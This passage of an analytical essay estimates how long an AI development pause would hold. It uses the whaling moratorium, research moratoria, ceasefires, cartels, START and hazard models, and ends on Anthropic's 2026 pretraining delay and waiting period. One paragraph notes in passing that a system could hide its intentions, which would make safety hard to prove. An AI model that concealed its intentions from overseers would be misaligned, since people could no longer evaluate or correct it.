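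The ban began with the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. Under the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the Commission would assess the ban's effects "by 1990 at the latest" and consider setting other limits. The ban is still in force forty years after it began.

### From a review to a lasting ban

Members approved the ban by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. They needed a three-quarters majority, and similar proposals had failed in 1972, 1973 and 1974. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* attributes the change to countries that had never hunted whales and began joining the commission in 1979.

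The rule requiring a three-quarters majority, which had blocked the ban, protected it once it passed. The zero limits applied to the first seasons "and thereafter", so whaling countries needed the same majority to lift them, and they couldn't get it. In 1989 the Commission refused even to let four Japanese coastal villages take 320 whales, as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium* reported.

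The scientific work went ahead, and the Commission adopted a new formula for setting safe catch limits. In 1994 Animal People's *Whales for missiles* described the Commission as "perhaps less than a year away" from ending the moratorium as a result. But according to Holt's *Dealing in Whales*, members never used the formula because they could not agree on how to make whalers comply with the limits. Holt calls the reasons essentially political. Research had largely dealt with the problem that the 1982 decision named, but the ban stayed because a different problem replaced it.

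### How three countries kept whaling

The whaling treaty lets a government opt out of a decision by objecting to it in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. In each of the first two Antarctic seasons under the ban, Japanese and Soviet ships killed 4,969 minkes, a small species of whale.

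Much of the enforcement then came through American pressure. In July 1986, after the United States moved to boycott Norwegian fish, Norway announced that it would stop commercial whaling, at least temporarily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Norway to Eliminate Whaling*. Japan withdrew its objections in stages in 1987 and 1988. Soviet commercial catches ended in 1987.

Norway never withdrew its objection, and in 1993 it resumed commercial whaling with a catch of 157 minke whales. Its catch peaked at 736 in 2014.

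Japan used a clause that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research. It killed 840 whales under such permits in the 31 years before the moratorium. From the start of the moratorium to 2009, it killed 8,715 minke whales in the Antarctic alone, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan skipped one Antarctic season and returned with a smaller hunt. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and began commercial whaling in its own waters.

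Iceland did not object to the ban in 1982. It killed about 90 whales a year under research permits until 1989, left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). When it rejoined, it entered a reservation to the ban. The Dutch Treaty Database records that several governments protested and that Mexico refused to recognise Iceland as a member. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. All three countries were still whaling in 2026, according to Species Unite's *Commercial whaling continues in three countries, 40 years after ban*.

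The next table combines the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches* with figures for 1983 from the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. It includes research catches but not subsistence hunts, which are mostly by indigenous peoples. The 1983 row includes the Antarctic season that ended that year, and later rows include the season that began in the year shown.

| Year | Norway | Japan | Iceland | Others | Total | Reduction from 1983 |
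|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1,869 | 4,443 | 448 | 4,632 | 11,392 | – |
| 1986 | 379 | 2,769 | 116 | 3,097 | 6,361 | 44% |
| 1990 | 5 | 327 | 0 | 0 | 332 | 97% |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,243 | 39 | 0 | 1,921 | 83% |
| 2018 | 454 | 640 | 152 | 0 | 1,246 | 89% |
| 2022 | 581 | 270 | 148 | 0 | 999 | 91% |

Japan's catch more than halved after it left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, because it stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Counting the commission's members would therefore give the wrong idea of how well the ban was working that year.

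### Collapse and erosion

The basic model accounts for none of this. The moratorium never collapsed, but it eroded, losing coverage while formally remaining in force. Whether an exit erodes a ban or ends it depends partly on the number of parties. When Iceland left in 1992, dozens of other members kept the ban going. If the United States or China left a two-party AI pause, the pause would probably end.

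To include erosion, let c(t) be the share of the restricted activity that the pause still covers at time t, assuming that it remains in force. The restraint it can be expected to deliver over a nominal length L is then

R(L) = ∫₀ᴸ c(t) S(t) dt

R(L) is measured in years of complete pause, so a year at 80% coverage counts as 0.8 of a year. If coverage is always total, c(t) is 1 and R(L) equals the expected held time.

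For a pause that has already happened, S(t) is 1 for as long as the pause held, so only coverage, c(t), matters. The last column of the table gives a rough c(t) for whaling, assuming whalers would otherwise have continued at their 1983 rate. From 1986 to 2022 they killed 43,880 whales outside the subsistence hunts, equal to 3.9 years of hunting at that rate. Those 37 years of moratorium were therefore equivalent to 33.1 years of a complete ban, or about 90% coverage.

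That is probably too generous, because whaling might have declined anyway. If catches had fallen by 5% a year from 1983 without a ban, a rate assumed only for illustration, whalers would have killed about 166,000 whales from 1986 to 2022. The moratorium would then have prevented about 74% of the killing over that period. For 2022 alone, the share would be 35%, because little whaling would have been left to prevent by then.

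For a future pause, steady erosion of coverage has the same effect as a higher hazard of collapse. If the hazard is h and coverage shrinks at a constant rate g, the product c(t)S(t) is e^(−(h+g)t), and the ceiling on what even an open-ended pause can be expected to deliver falls from 1/h to 1/(h + g). If both rates are 0.1 a year, the ceiling falls from ten years to five. The whaling moratorium's coverage shrank much more slowly, by about 1% a year in its worst period, 1990 to 2005.

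The leaks may even have helped the moratorium last. Norway could hunt minkes without having to overturn the ban for everyone else, so the lost coverage may have lowered the hazard. That trade would be much riskier for an AI pause. Killing a thousand whales in a year does not undo the protection of the rest, but a single developer outside an AI pause could build the system that the pause was meant to prevent. Measuring c(t) as a share of the world's computing power would hide this risk, because a pause could cover 95% of the chips and still fail if the other 5% were enough to advance the frontier.

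### Why an AI pause might harden

Some people think an AI pause would follow the same path, and that the danger is a pause that never ends. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. One of his examples was Germany, where the government planned a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the moratorium became part of a complete phase-out.

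Barnett gave several reasons why governments might keep extending an AI pause. If they demanded proof that a new system was safe, developers might be unable to supply it for decades, since a system could hide its intentions. Unused computing power would also build up, so the jump in capabilities on restarting would look more frightening each year. And people with other goals, such as protecting jobs, could start to support the pause.

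The 1958 nuclear test halt, another of Barnett's examples, is weaker. Barnett counted it among temporary moratoria that became lasting bans, citing the 1963 treaty against tests above ground. But the halt had collapsed two years before the treaty, so the later ban isn't evidence that the moratorium hardened.

Bostrom (2026) also warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a brief moratorium could become a de facto permanent ban. One possible mechanism is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. An AI authority might likewise plan to let development restart next year, then postpone it again each time the date arrived.

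An example shows how officials could keep postponing a restart indefinitely. Suppose that restarting carries an immediate risk of 10 units and brings 15 units of benefit later, and that officials give anything in the future half the weight of the present. Restarting today is worth half of 15 minus the full 10, or −2.5. Restarting next year is worth half of 15 minus half of 10, or +2.5. Officials therefore prefer to wait a year, and in a year they will prefer to wait again for the same reason, even though they agree throughout that the benefits exceed the risk.

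Bostrom's other mechanism, turnover, does not require such inconsistency. People who are neither very old nor very sick have a personal interest in waiting for safer AI, even for decades. If such people always hold power, each new group may postpone the restart for the same reason as the last. Turnover also helped create the whaling ban, but in a different way. The countries that joined the International Whaling Commission in 1979–82 had no whaling industry to protect, and they changed the majority.

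In the notation used for renewable pauses, both mechanisms raise r, the chance of renewal, toward 1. It is less clear how they affect h, the hazard within each term.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on improving chips and on rapidly growing investment, which in turn depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would break that momentum and "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding during which only the chips would keep improving. If this is right, the pressure to end a pause would weaken as investors left. Progress might also be slow after a restart, so the effective delay could be longer than the pause itself. The usual worry is the opposite, that developers will catch up quickly with the chips they have accumulated. The argument is weakest for governments, which can fund a military programme even when private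 investors won't.

Others find an endless pause implausible. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a halt lasting extremely long, because people won't forget a technology with such large benefits. Bostrom thinks that where there are several actors, competition would probably prevent endless postponement. The worry is greater with a single dominant actor, or with an international body that has broad discretion over timing. Bostrom also thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

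### Whaling and AI compared

Whaling was already in decline when the Commission banned it. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics recorded 31,905 large whales killed in 1973–74 and 1,683 in 1982–83. The number of catcher boats fell from 166 to 23, and oil production fell by 95%. Earlier restrictions caused part of the decline, but other oils had also replaced whale oil in most uses. Minke catches held steady at about 10,000 a year, but most countries gave up very little in 1986, and every year afterwards there were fewer whalers to push for whaling to resume.

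Frontier AI is growing quickly, and governments want it for military as well as economic reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", in a passage Lifland quotes. A country that broke the whaling ban got some meat and faced a diplomatic dispute, but it gained no military advantage, so its neighbours had no need to follow. If one country broke an AI pause, its rivals would feel strong pressure to break it too.

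The moratorium's survival is also weak evidence that its yearly chance of ending fell. With a constant 2% chance of ending each year, a ban would have a 45% chance of lasting 40 years, so a ban that was durable from the start explains the record about as well as one that hardened. The timing of the threats does suggest hardening. Large-scale hunting under objections took place in the first two seasons, and in 1994 observers expected the ban to end. Since then, the whaling countries have mostly found ways around it.

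An AI pause could become politically entrenched even as technical progress made it harder to keep. Carlsmith is concerned that better algorithms could get more out of unmonitored chips. Barnett expected the cost of training to fall so far that keeping a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

Adding the two trends gives the total hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard from politics starts at 0.2 a year and halves every five years, while the hazard from technology starts at 0.02 and doubles every five years. The total falls from 0.22 to about 0.13 after eight years, then rises, returning to 0.22 before year 17. In this example, the ban would harden for about eight years and then weaken.

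### If the hazard does fall

If the political trend prevailed, a later end date would add much more to the time a pause is expected to hold. The next table shows that time in years for a pause with a constant hazard of 0.2 a year and for one whose hazard drops to 0.05 after five years. These rates are also invented.

| Nominal length | Hazard stays at 0.2 | Hazard drops to 0.05 after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
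| 5 years | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10 years | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| 20 years | 4.91 | 7.04 |
| No end date | 5.00 | 10.52 |

If the risk of a pause ending falls as it ages, extending a ten-year pause to twenty adds two and a quarter years of expected delay instead of seven months. The point at which an extra year of pause adds only a tenth of a year of expected delay moves from 11.5 years to 31. Someone who expects a pause to harden with age therefore has good reason to ask for decades, provided the extra decades are useful.

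Much of a longer pause may come after the safety work is finished. If that work takes ten years, an open-ended pause with the falling hazard has a 29% chance of still being in force when it ends, and would then last another twenty years on average. More than half of the pause's expected 10.5 years would therefore come after the work was finished. With the constant hazard, the expected overrun is only about eight months.

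People disagree about how bad it would be if a pause overran. Bostrom points to the roughly 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of whom advanced AI might save. KatjaGrace thinks the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little. Some supporters of a pause want it to last, and *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes plans to use the time to "fortify" the pause so that it can continue indefinitely.

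Negotiators who want a pause that is hard to end at first but easier to end later could change the default partway through. For example, the pause could continue by default for ten years, then lapse unless the parties voted to renew it. The whaling text set a date for a review, but it included no test for ending the ban and did not make ending it the default. A lapse date would limit the overrun only if the parties let it take effect, and officials who always preferred to restart next year would keep renewing the pause. Choosing the date also requires a guess about how long the safety work will take. If the work needed fifteen years and the parties failed to renew at ten, the pause would end five years too soon. Without a lapse date, its hazard at that point would have been low enough to give it a 78% chance of lasting until the work was done.

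## Research moratoria, ceasefires and cartels: can a collapse rate be estimated?

Most of the tables so far assume a hazard of 0.2 a year. To replace that assumption with an estimate, we would need a record of many pauses and how many of them collapsed. The three nuclear test halts and the whaling ban include only one clear collapse. Scientists have also paused their own research several times, and scholars in other fields have measured how long peace settlements and price-fixing agreements last.

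### Two research pauses that ended by decision

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that *E. coli*, a gut bacterium common in laboratories, could carry the new genes into people. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), covered experiments that would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into a form that bacteria could copy. The group set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to contain them. It also called for an international meeting early the next year.

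Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to let most of the work resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment and matched them to types of experiment. A few experiments stayed on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in July 1976. The broad pause lasted seven months, until Asilomar, or two years if it ended only with the guidelines.

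The pause was easy to keep. The new techniques had no practical use yet, whereas AI developers have products to sell and investors to pay. NIH also funded the vast majority of the American projects, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

The second case is gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, partly to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) tied the pause to a review of risks and benefits. The review led to a framework for vetting such projects. On the day the framework was issued, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of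 the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause, which had lasted 38 months.

The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Counting every project equally, the pause was equivalent to a complete halt of 1.7 years if officials granted all the exemptions at the start, or 3.2 years if they granted them all at the end.

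A second suspension began on 5 May 2025, when the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials finished a new policy. It gave them 120 days to write the policy, and they took 441. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now bans federal funding for such research indefinitely, and lets agencies fund borderline projects after an independent review. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, with a final deadline of 16 January 2027. Unless they have finished early, a suspension planned for about four months has now lasted nineteen.

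The American Society for Microbiology thinks the new policy's broad definitions will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. For now, the policy also does not cover privately funded research.

### Why a planned end is not a collapse

The 1974 and 2014 pauses both ended because the people in charge decided the pauses had served their purpose, so we don't know when either would have collapsed if it had continued. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. If a patient moves abroad in the third year of a drug trial, the doctors know the patient survived at least that long, and they can count that time without recording a death. A pause that is still in force is also censored.

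With a constant hazard, the best estimate is simple:

hazard = number of collapses / total years observed

A censored pause adds its years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. The next table applies this rule to seven halts. One is a year-long moratorium on H5N1 bird flu research. According to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, it began in 2012 after two groups made the virus spread through the air between ferrets.

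| Halt | Years observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three-power nuclear test halt, 1958–61 | 2.8 | Collapsed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 0.6 | Ended by decision |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | 1.4 | Ended by decision |
| H5N1 research, 2012–13 | 1.0 | Ended by decision |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | 3.2 | Ended by decision |
| Gain-of-function funding, from 2025 | 1.6 | Treated as still in force |
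| US nuclear tests, from 1992 | 34 | Still in force |

Excluding the last row, the six halts add up to 10.6 years. Five of them ended, one by collapse. Counting every ending as a collapse gives a hazard of 0.47 a year, or an average life of about two years. Counting only the real collapse gives 0.09 a year, or an average life of more than ten years.

Neither figure is very reliable. With one collapse in 10.6 years, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.53 collapses per year. Adding the US test halt cuts the estimate from 0.09 to 0.02, and adding forty years of the whaling moratorium would then halve it. The estimate therefore depends more on which cases are included than on what happened in most of them.

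Censoring also assumes that the pauses that ended by decision were no closer to collapse than the ones that continued. Officials may well lift a pause because they see that people are about to break it. The Soviet leadership let its test halt expire while it worried about falling behind, and if it had extended the halt, a breach might have followed a few months later. If such cases are common, treating planned ends as censored underestimates the hazard.

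Another approach is to estimate a separate hazard for each way a pause can end, which statisticians call *competing risks*. Suppose a pause has a hazard of 0.1 a year of collapse and 0.4 a year of a decision to lift it. It lasts two years on average, and one in five such pauses ends in collapse. Suppose governments then replace the power to lift it early with a fixed ten-year term. If the collapse hazard stays at 0.1, the pause is expected to hold for 6.3 years. An analyst who mistook the combined rate of 0.5 for the collapse hazard would predict only 2.0 years, and would conclude that a term longer than the first few years was not worth negotiating for.

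The hazard to use therefore depends on the question. A forecast of how long a pause like the one in 1974 will stay in force should include both risks. Someone deciding whether to write ten years or twenty into a treaty should use only the risk of collapse, though that risk might not stay the same, because parties who lose a lawful way out may be more tempted to cheat.

### Pauses that never began

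In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, including many AI scientists, but no pause followed.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of a debate on AI pauses later that year could not find anyone to defend the letter's request for a six-month pause. People had signed the letter to show support for various stronger positions. Many also thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might have run its full term without delaying anything.

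An estimate of the collapse rate cannot include a pause that never starts, because it is never in force and so cannot collapse. The record contains only pauses that somebody agreed to, and people agree most readily when they have little to lose. The DNA moratorium started because a small research community could be persuaded to wait for a meeting. An AI pause that campaigners pushed through against the wishes of the companies and half the government would probably face a higher risk of collapse at any given time than the pauses on record.

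For the same reason, the expected held time of a *proposal*, which is E(L) multiplied by the chance that the pause begins, is much shorter than that of a pause. At a hazard of 0.2, a ten-year pause holds for 4.3 years on average. If a campaign for one has a 10% chance of success, its expected yield is about five months of pause.

Short-lived pauses may also be missing from the record, because historians remember a halt that lasted three years more easily than one that collapsed within two weeks. Missing these pauses would again make the estimated hazard too low, especially for the first few weeks.

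### Peace after war

Wars provide far more cases. In *Why Peace Endures*, Caplan (2017) reports that 59 of 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 later fell back into violent conflict, some more than once. Caplan also cites an estimate that 40% of countries coming out of a civil war return to violence within ten years. If the risk were constant over the decade, that would be a hazard of 0.05 a year.

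We can't turn the share of 59 in 105 into a rate without knowing how long each country was at peace, although it looks like a worse record. A country whose war ended in 1950 had six decades to relapse, while one whose war ended in 2012 had a year.

Individual ceasefires in civil wars fail much faster. If a single battle death counts as the end of a ceasefire, half of preliminary ceasefires end within three months, as do 30% of those meant to be definitive. These rates correspond to constant hazards of about 2.8 and 1.4 a year, both more than 25 times the 0.05 for peace after civil war, although they come from the same kind of conflict.

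Much of the gap comes from definitions. Under the strict test, a single shooting can end a ceasefire without restarting the war, and ceasefires last longer in the data when the threshold is 100 deaths. The same problem would arise with an AI pause. The hazard could be very high if one hidden training run counts as a collapse, but it could be low, even while cheating spreads, if only a government's open withdrawal counts. Anyone who quotes a collapse rate for AI pauses needs to say which definition they are using.

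Peace settlements resemble an AI pause in that the parties distrust each other, have a lot to lose, and cannot call on a court to enforce the deal. But breaches of a peace settlement are easier to see, because observers usually notice when shelling resumes and might miss a training run in an undeclared data centre. A side that returns to war also does itself great harm, whereas a government that secretly resumed AI development might expect to gain.

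Ceasefires between states last longer when they include demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. This may be partly because countries sign strong agreements when peace is already likely. But the pattern remains after allowing for how decisively the war ended, how damaging it was and how strong each side was, which is some evidence that the provisions themselves help.

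Findings of this kind usually come from a *proportional hazards* model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard shared by all the agreements, x is a feature such as the presence of peacekeepers, and e^β is the factor by which that feature multiplies the hazard. If e^β is 0.5, peacekeepers halve the hazard at every age of the agreement. In the most common version of the model, researchers can estimate β without estimating the baseline. These studies are therefore better at identifying what makes an agreement last than at estimating its chance of collapse next year. A negotiator could reasonably borrow the idea that inspections and dispute commissions lower the hazard, but it would be much harder to defend borrowing the baseline from a ceasefire.

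### Price-fixing cartels

A cartel is an agreement among competing companies to keep prices high or limit sales. Each member could earn more by secretly cutting its price or selling more than its share, so members have to watch one another, and a new competitor outside the cartel can ruin it. An AI pause among companies would face much the same pressures.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) applies a competing-risks model to 81 international cartels that were active after 1990 and had ended by 2007. The model separates "death by antitrust", in which the authorities break up a cartel, from natural death through defection, internal disputes or new competitors. The cartels lasted eight years on average, according to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*.

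An average cartel duration of eight years implies a collapse rate of 0.125 a year, but this includes cartels that prosecutors ended. An AI pause would have no equivalent of those prosecutors, so the relevant rate is the lower one at which cartels collapse on their own. If, for illustration, antitrust action caused half of the endings, that rate would be about 0.06 a year.

The two risks may not be independent, however. Levenstein and Suslow found that the probability of cartel death from *any* cause rose significantly after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up enforcement, plausibly because members trust each other less when any of them might confess in return for amnesty. A rate estimated from cartels of the 1980s would therefore have been wrong for those of the late 1990s. Similarly, a hazard estimated while Washington and Beijing were on good terms might be useless after a crisis.

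The sample also has selection problems. In an earlier paper, Suslow and Levenstein limited their conclusions to cartels that left enough records for prosecution. A cartel that collapsed after a month may have left none, and a very successful one may still be operating undetected. Long-lived cartels are also more likely to be active during the period studied. If the hazard is constant, the cartels in force on any given day will last twice as long on average as cartels in general. This bias is smaller for a sample that covers many years, and leaving out cartels that survived past 2007 lowers the average.

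A larger sample would not fix this. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) analyses more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. A constant hazard estimated from that many endings would have a standard error of only about 4%. The estimate would be precise for prosecuted American cartels, but we would still not know how far an AI pause resembles one.

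There are good reasons to doubt that an AI pause would closely resemble a cartel. Cartels are mostly secret and illegal, which makes them harder to run than a public agreement with inspectors. But a company that cheats on a cartel gains some sales, and the other members can punish it with a price war and then resume the cartel. A company or country that cheated on an AI pause might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

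### Thirty years of START

The START treaties are a smaller sample, but the parties were more closely matched. START I limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from December 1994 until its fifteen-year term ended in December 2009. New START took effect in February 2011 and, with a five-year extension, lasted until February 2026. Binding limits were in force for a total of thirty years, excluding a fourteen-month gap between the treaties, and neither country withdrew.

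Even if the hazard were a constant 0.10 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collapses in thirty years, so 0.10 is a reasonable upper bound. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, although it said it would keep to the numerical limits. If the suspension counts as a collapse, there has been one in about 27 years, which gives a hazard of 0.04 a year.

START shows that two rivals can keep limits on their most important weapons for decades, with inspections for much of that time. But the limits were easy to accept because each side kept enough warheads to destroy the other, so a few hundred more would have brought little advantage. START also capped deployed weapons without restricting research.

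Withdrawals from treaties with many members are a poorer guide to how often agreements collapse. A treaty can survive them, as the whaling moratorium did, so counting each withdrawal as a collapse would overstate the rate.

### Strong and weak agreements mixed together

All of these records combine agreements that differ in strength, and this affects the shape of the hazard. Suppose that half of all pauses are durable, with a constant hazard of 0.05 a year, and half are fragile, with a constant hazard of 0.5. Nobody can tell them apart at the start. The survival curve for a pause drawn at random is the average of the two curves:

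S(t) = ½e^(−0.05t) + ½e^(−0.5t)

The fragile pauses drop out first, so the older a pause gets, the more likely it is to be one of the durable ones.

| Age of pause | Chance of still being in force | Chance that a surviving pause is durable | Hazard at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50% | 0.275 |
| 2 years | 64% | 71% | 0.18 |
| 5 years | 43% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 31% | 99% | 0.055 |
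| 20 years | 18% | Over 99.9% | 0.050 |

The hazard falls by four-fifths in ten years, even though no individual pause becomes any safer. The whaling ban, by contrast, may have hardened, meaning that the agreement itself grew stronger. If a pause hardens with age, a concession that keeps it alive for another year also makes the following years safer, whereas in a mixture the concession leaves a fragile pause as fragile as before.

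The two explanations produce the same survival curve, so researchers cannot tell them apart using only data on how long pauses last. They can allow for hidden differences by giving each case its own unobserved multiplier on the hazard. *The Determinants of Cartel Duration*, by Abrantes-Metz, Connor and Metz, uses this approach, called a mixed proportional hazard model. Researchers still have to assume something about how the multipliers are distributed.

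The same arithmetic applies to a single pause whose hazard we don't know. Suppose a negotiator thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5 and is considering extending the pause from ten years to twenty. The correct method is to work out the gain in expected held time for each hazard and then average the gains. The extension adds 4.8 years if the hazard is 0.05 and about five days if it is 0.5, for an average of 2.4 years. Averaging the hazards first, to get 0.275, and then using the constant-hazard formula gives a gain of only 0.2 years.

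Using the average collapse rate instead of the mixture of rates understates how much longer a pause will hold if it is extended. An extension adds a lot of time when the collapse rate is low and almost none when it is high, and the average rate is high enough that it adds almost none. With the average rate, an extra year of planned pause adds less than a tenth of a year once the pause is 8.4 years long, compared with 32 years for the mixture.

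Even a small chance that the pause is durable substantially affects the estimate. If the negotiator puts a 10% chance on the hazard being 0.05 and a 90% chance on 0.5, extending the pause from ten to twenty years still adds almost six months. Using the average rate, 0.455, would give eight days.

With a wider spread of possibilities, the ceiling can disappear altogether. Suppose that the hazard could be any positive number, with an average of 0.2 and lower values more likely than higher ones, following an exponential distribution. The chance that the pause is still in force after t years is then

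S(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.2t)

and the expected held time is 5 × ln(1 + 0.2L), which keeps growing for as long as L does. A ten-year pause holds for 5.5 years on average and a twenty-year pause for 8.0. With a *known* hazard of 0.2, the figures were 4.3 and 4.9, and the ceiling was five.

Half of these pauses would be over within five years, so this doesn't mean that a permanent pause would last for ever. The endless growth comes from the small chance that the hazard is extremely close to zero, and we can't estimate that chance from any historical record. An agreement with a hazard of 0.01 a year lasts a century on average and has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. One with a hazard of 0.001 lasts a thousand years on average and has a 97% chance of lasting thirty. Thirty years of observation would hardly distinguish the two.

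### How wide a range the record supports

The next table shows the constant hazard rate implied by each record and the value, at that rate, of extending a ten-year pause to twenty years. The halts are the first six in the earlier table.

| Record | What counts as the end | Hazard per year | Expected years gained from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| START treaties | Russia's 2023 suspension | 0.04 | 5.8 |
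| Peace after civil war | Return to violent conflict | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| Six research and testing halts | Collapse only | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| International cartels | Any ending | 0.125 | 1.6 |
| Definitive ceasefires | One death in battle | 1.4 | Almost none |
| Preliminary ceasefires | One death in battle | 2.8 | Almost none |

The hazards differ by a factor of about seventy. Averaging them would be a mistake because the rows count different events and the list depends on which topics scholars happened to study.

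For a formal pause between governments that has survived its first few months, a collapse rate of 0.02 to 0.5 a year seems defensible. The low end is the estimate from all seven halts, including the US test halt that has lasted 34 years. The high end is close to the upper confidence limit for the other six. The range depends on a judgement about which records are relevant, and a new kind of agreement could fall outside it. The rate might be well above 0.5 for a voluntary pause among companies, or for one that either side could break in secret for a large military advantage. The ceasefire figures suggest that it could be higher still in the first three months.

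The record gives no good reason to prefer a collapse rate of 0.2 to one of 0.05 or 0.4, but it does count against more extreme views. Rival governments have kept limits on important weapons for decades, so such agreements do not always fail within a few years. Enough settlements have broken down, however, that a twenty-year pause cannot be counted on to last twenty years.

More data would accumulate slowly. Researchers would need to observe about 23 collapses to estimate a constant hazard to within a factor of 1.5 either way with 95% confidence. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, that would take a combined total of about 230 years of pauses, all similar enough to pool.

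In the meantime, a forecaster can use the whole range of hazards in the calculation. Suppose probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.02 to 0.5, so that the hazard is as likely to be below 0.1 as above it. Extending a pause from ten years to twenty then adds 2.9 expected years, compared with 1.2 at the average hazard of 0.15. Nearly nine-tenths of the 2.9 years comes from hazards below 0.1. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about a twenty-year pause because only one of them thinks a hazard as low as START's is possible for AI.

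## Anthropic's 2026 delay and waiting periods: from time held to delay gained

Estimates of the hazard rate help predict how long a pause will last. The effective delay is usually shorter than the pause, even if everyone follows the rules throughout, because research the rules don't cover continues and computing power keeps growing.

How much shorter the delay is than the pause depends on what the pause stops. In November 2026 Anthropic announced two measures that let most of its research continue, and forecasters had modelled both within two days.

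### Anthropic's two measures

Anthropic's first measure was to postpone *pretraining*, the long opening stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

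Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). It postpones the pretraining run but not the rest of the company's research and development (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*). But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

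The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a longer waiting period, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

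### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the delay gained from the postponement is two to three days, only 5% to 7% of six weeks. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay, but only slightly.

Pretraining is only one of many steps in developing a model, so other research can continue while the run waits. Researchers can test new methods on smaller models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the safety researcher annawang (2026) calls this build-up of research progress an algorithmic overhang, and prefers rules that restrict the use of new models over rules that delay training.

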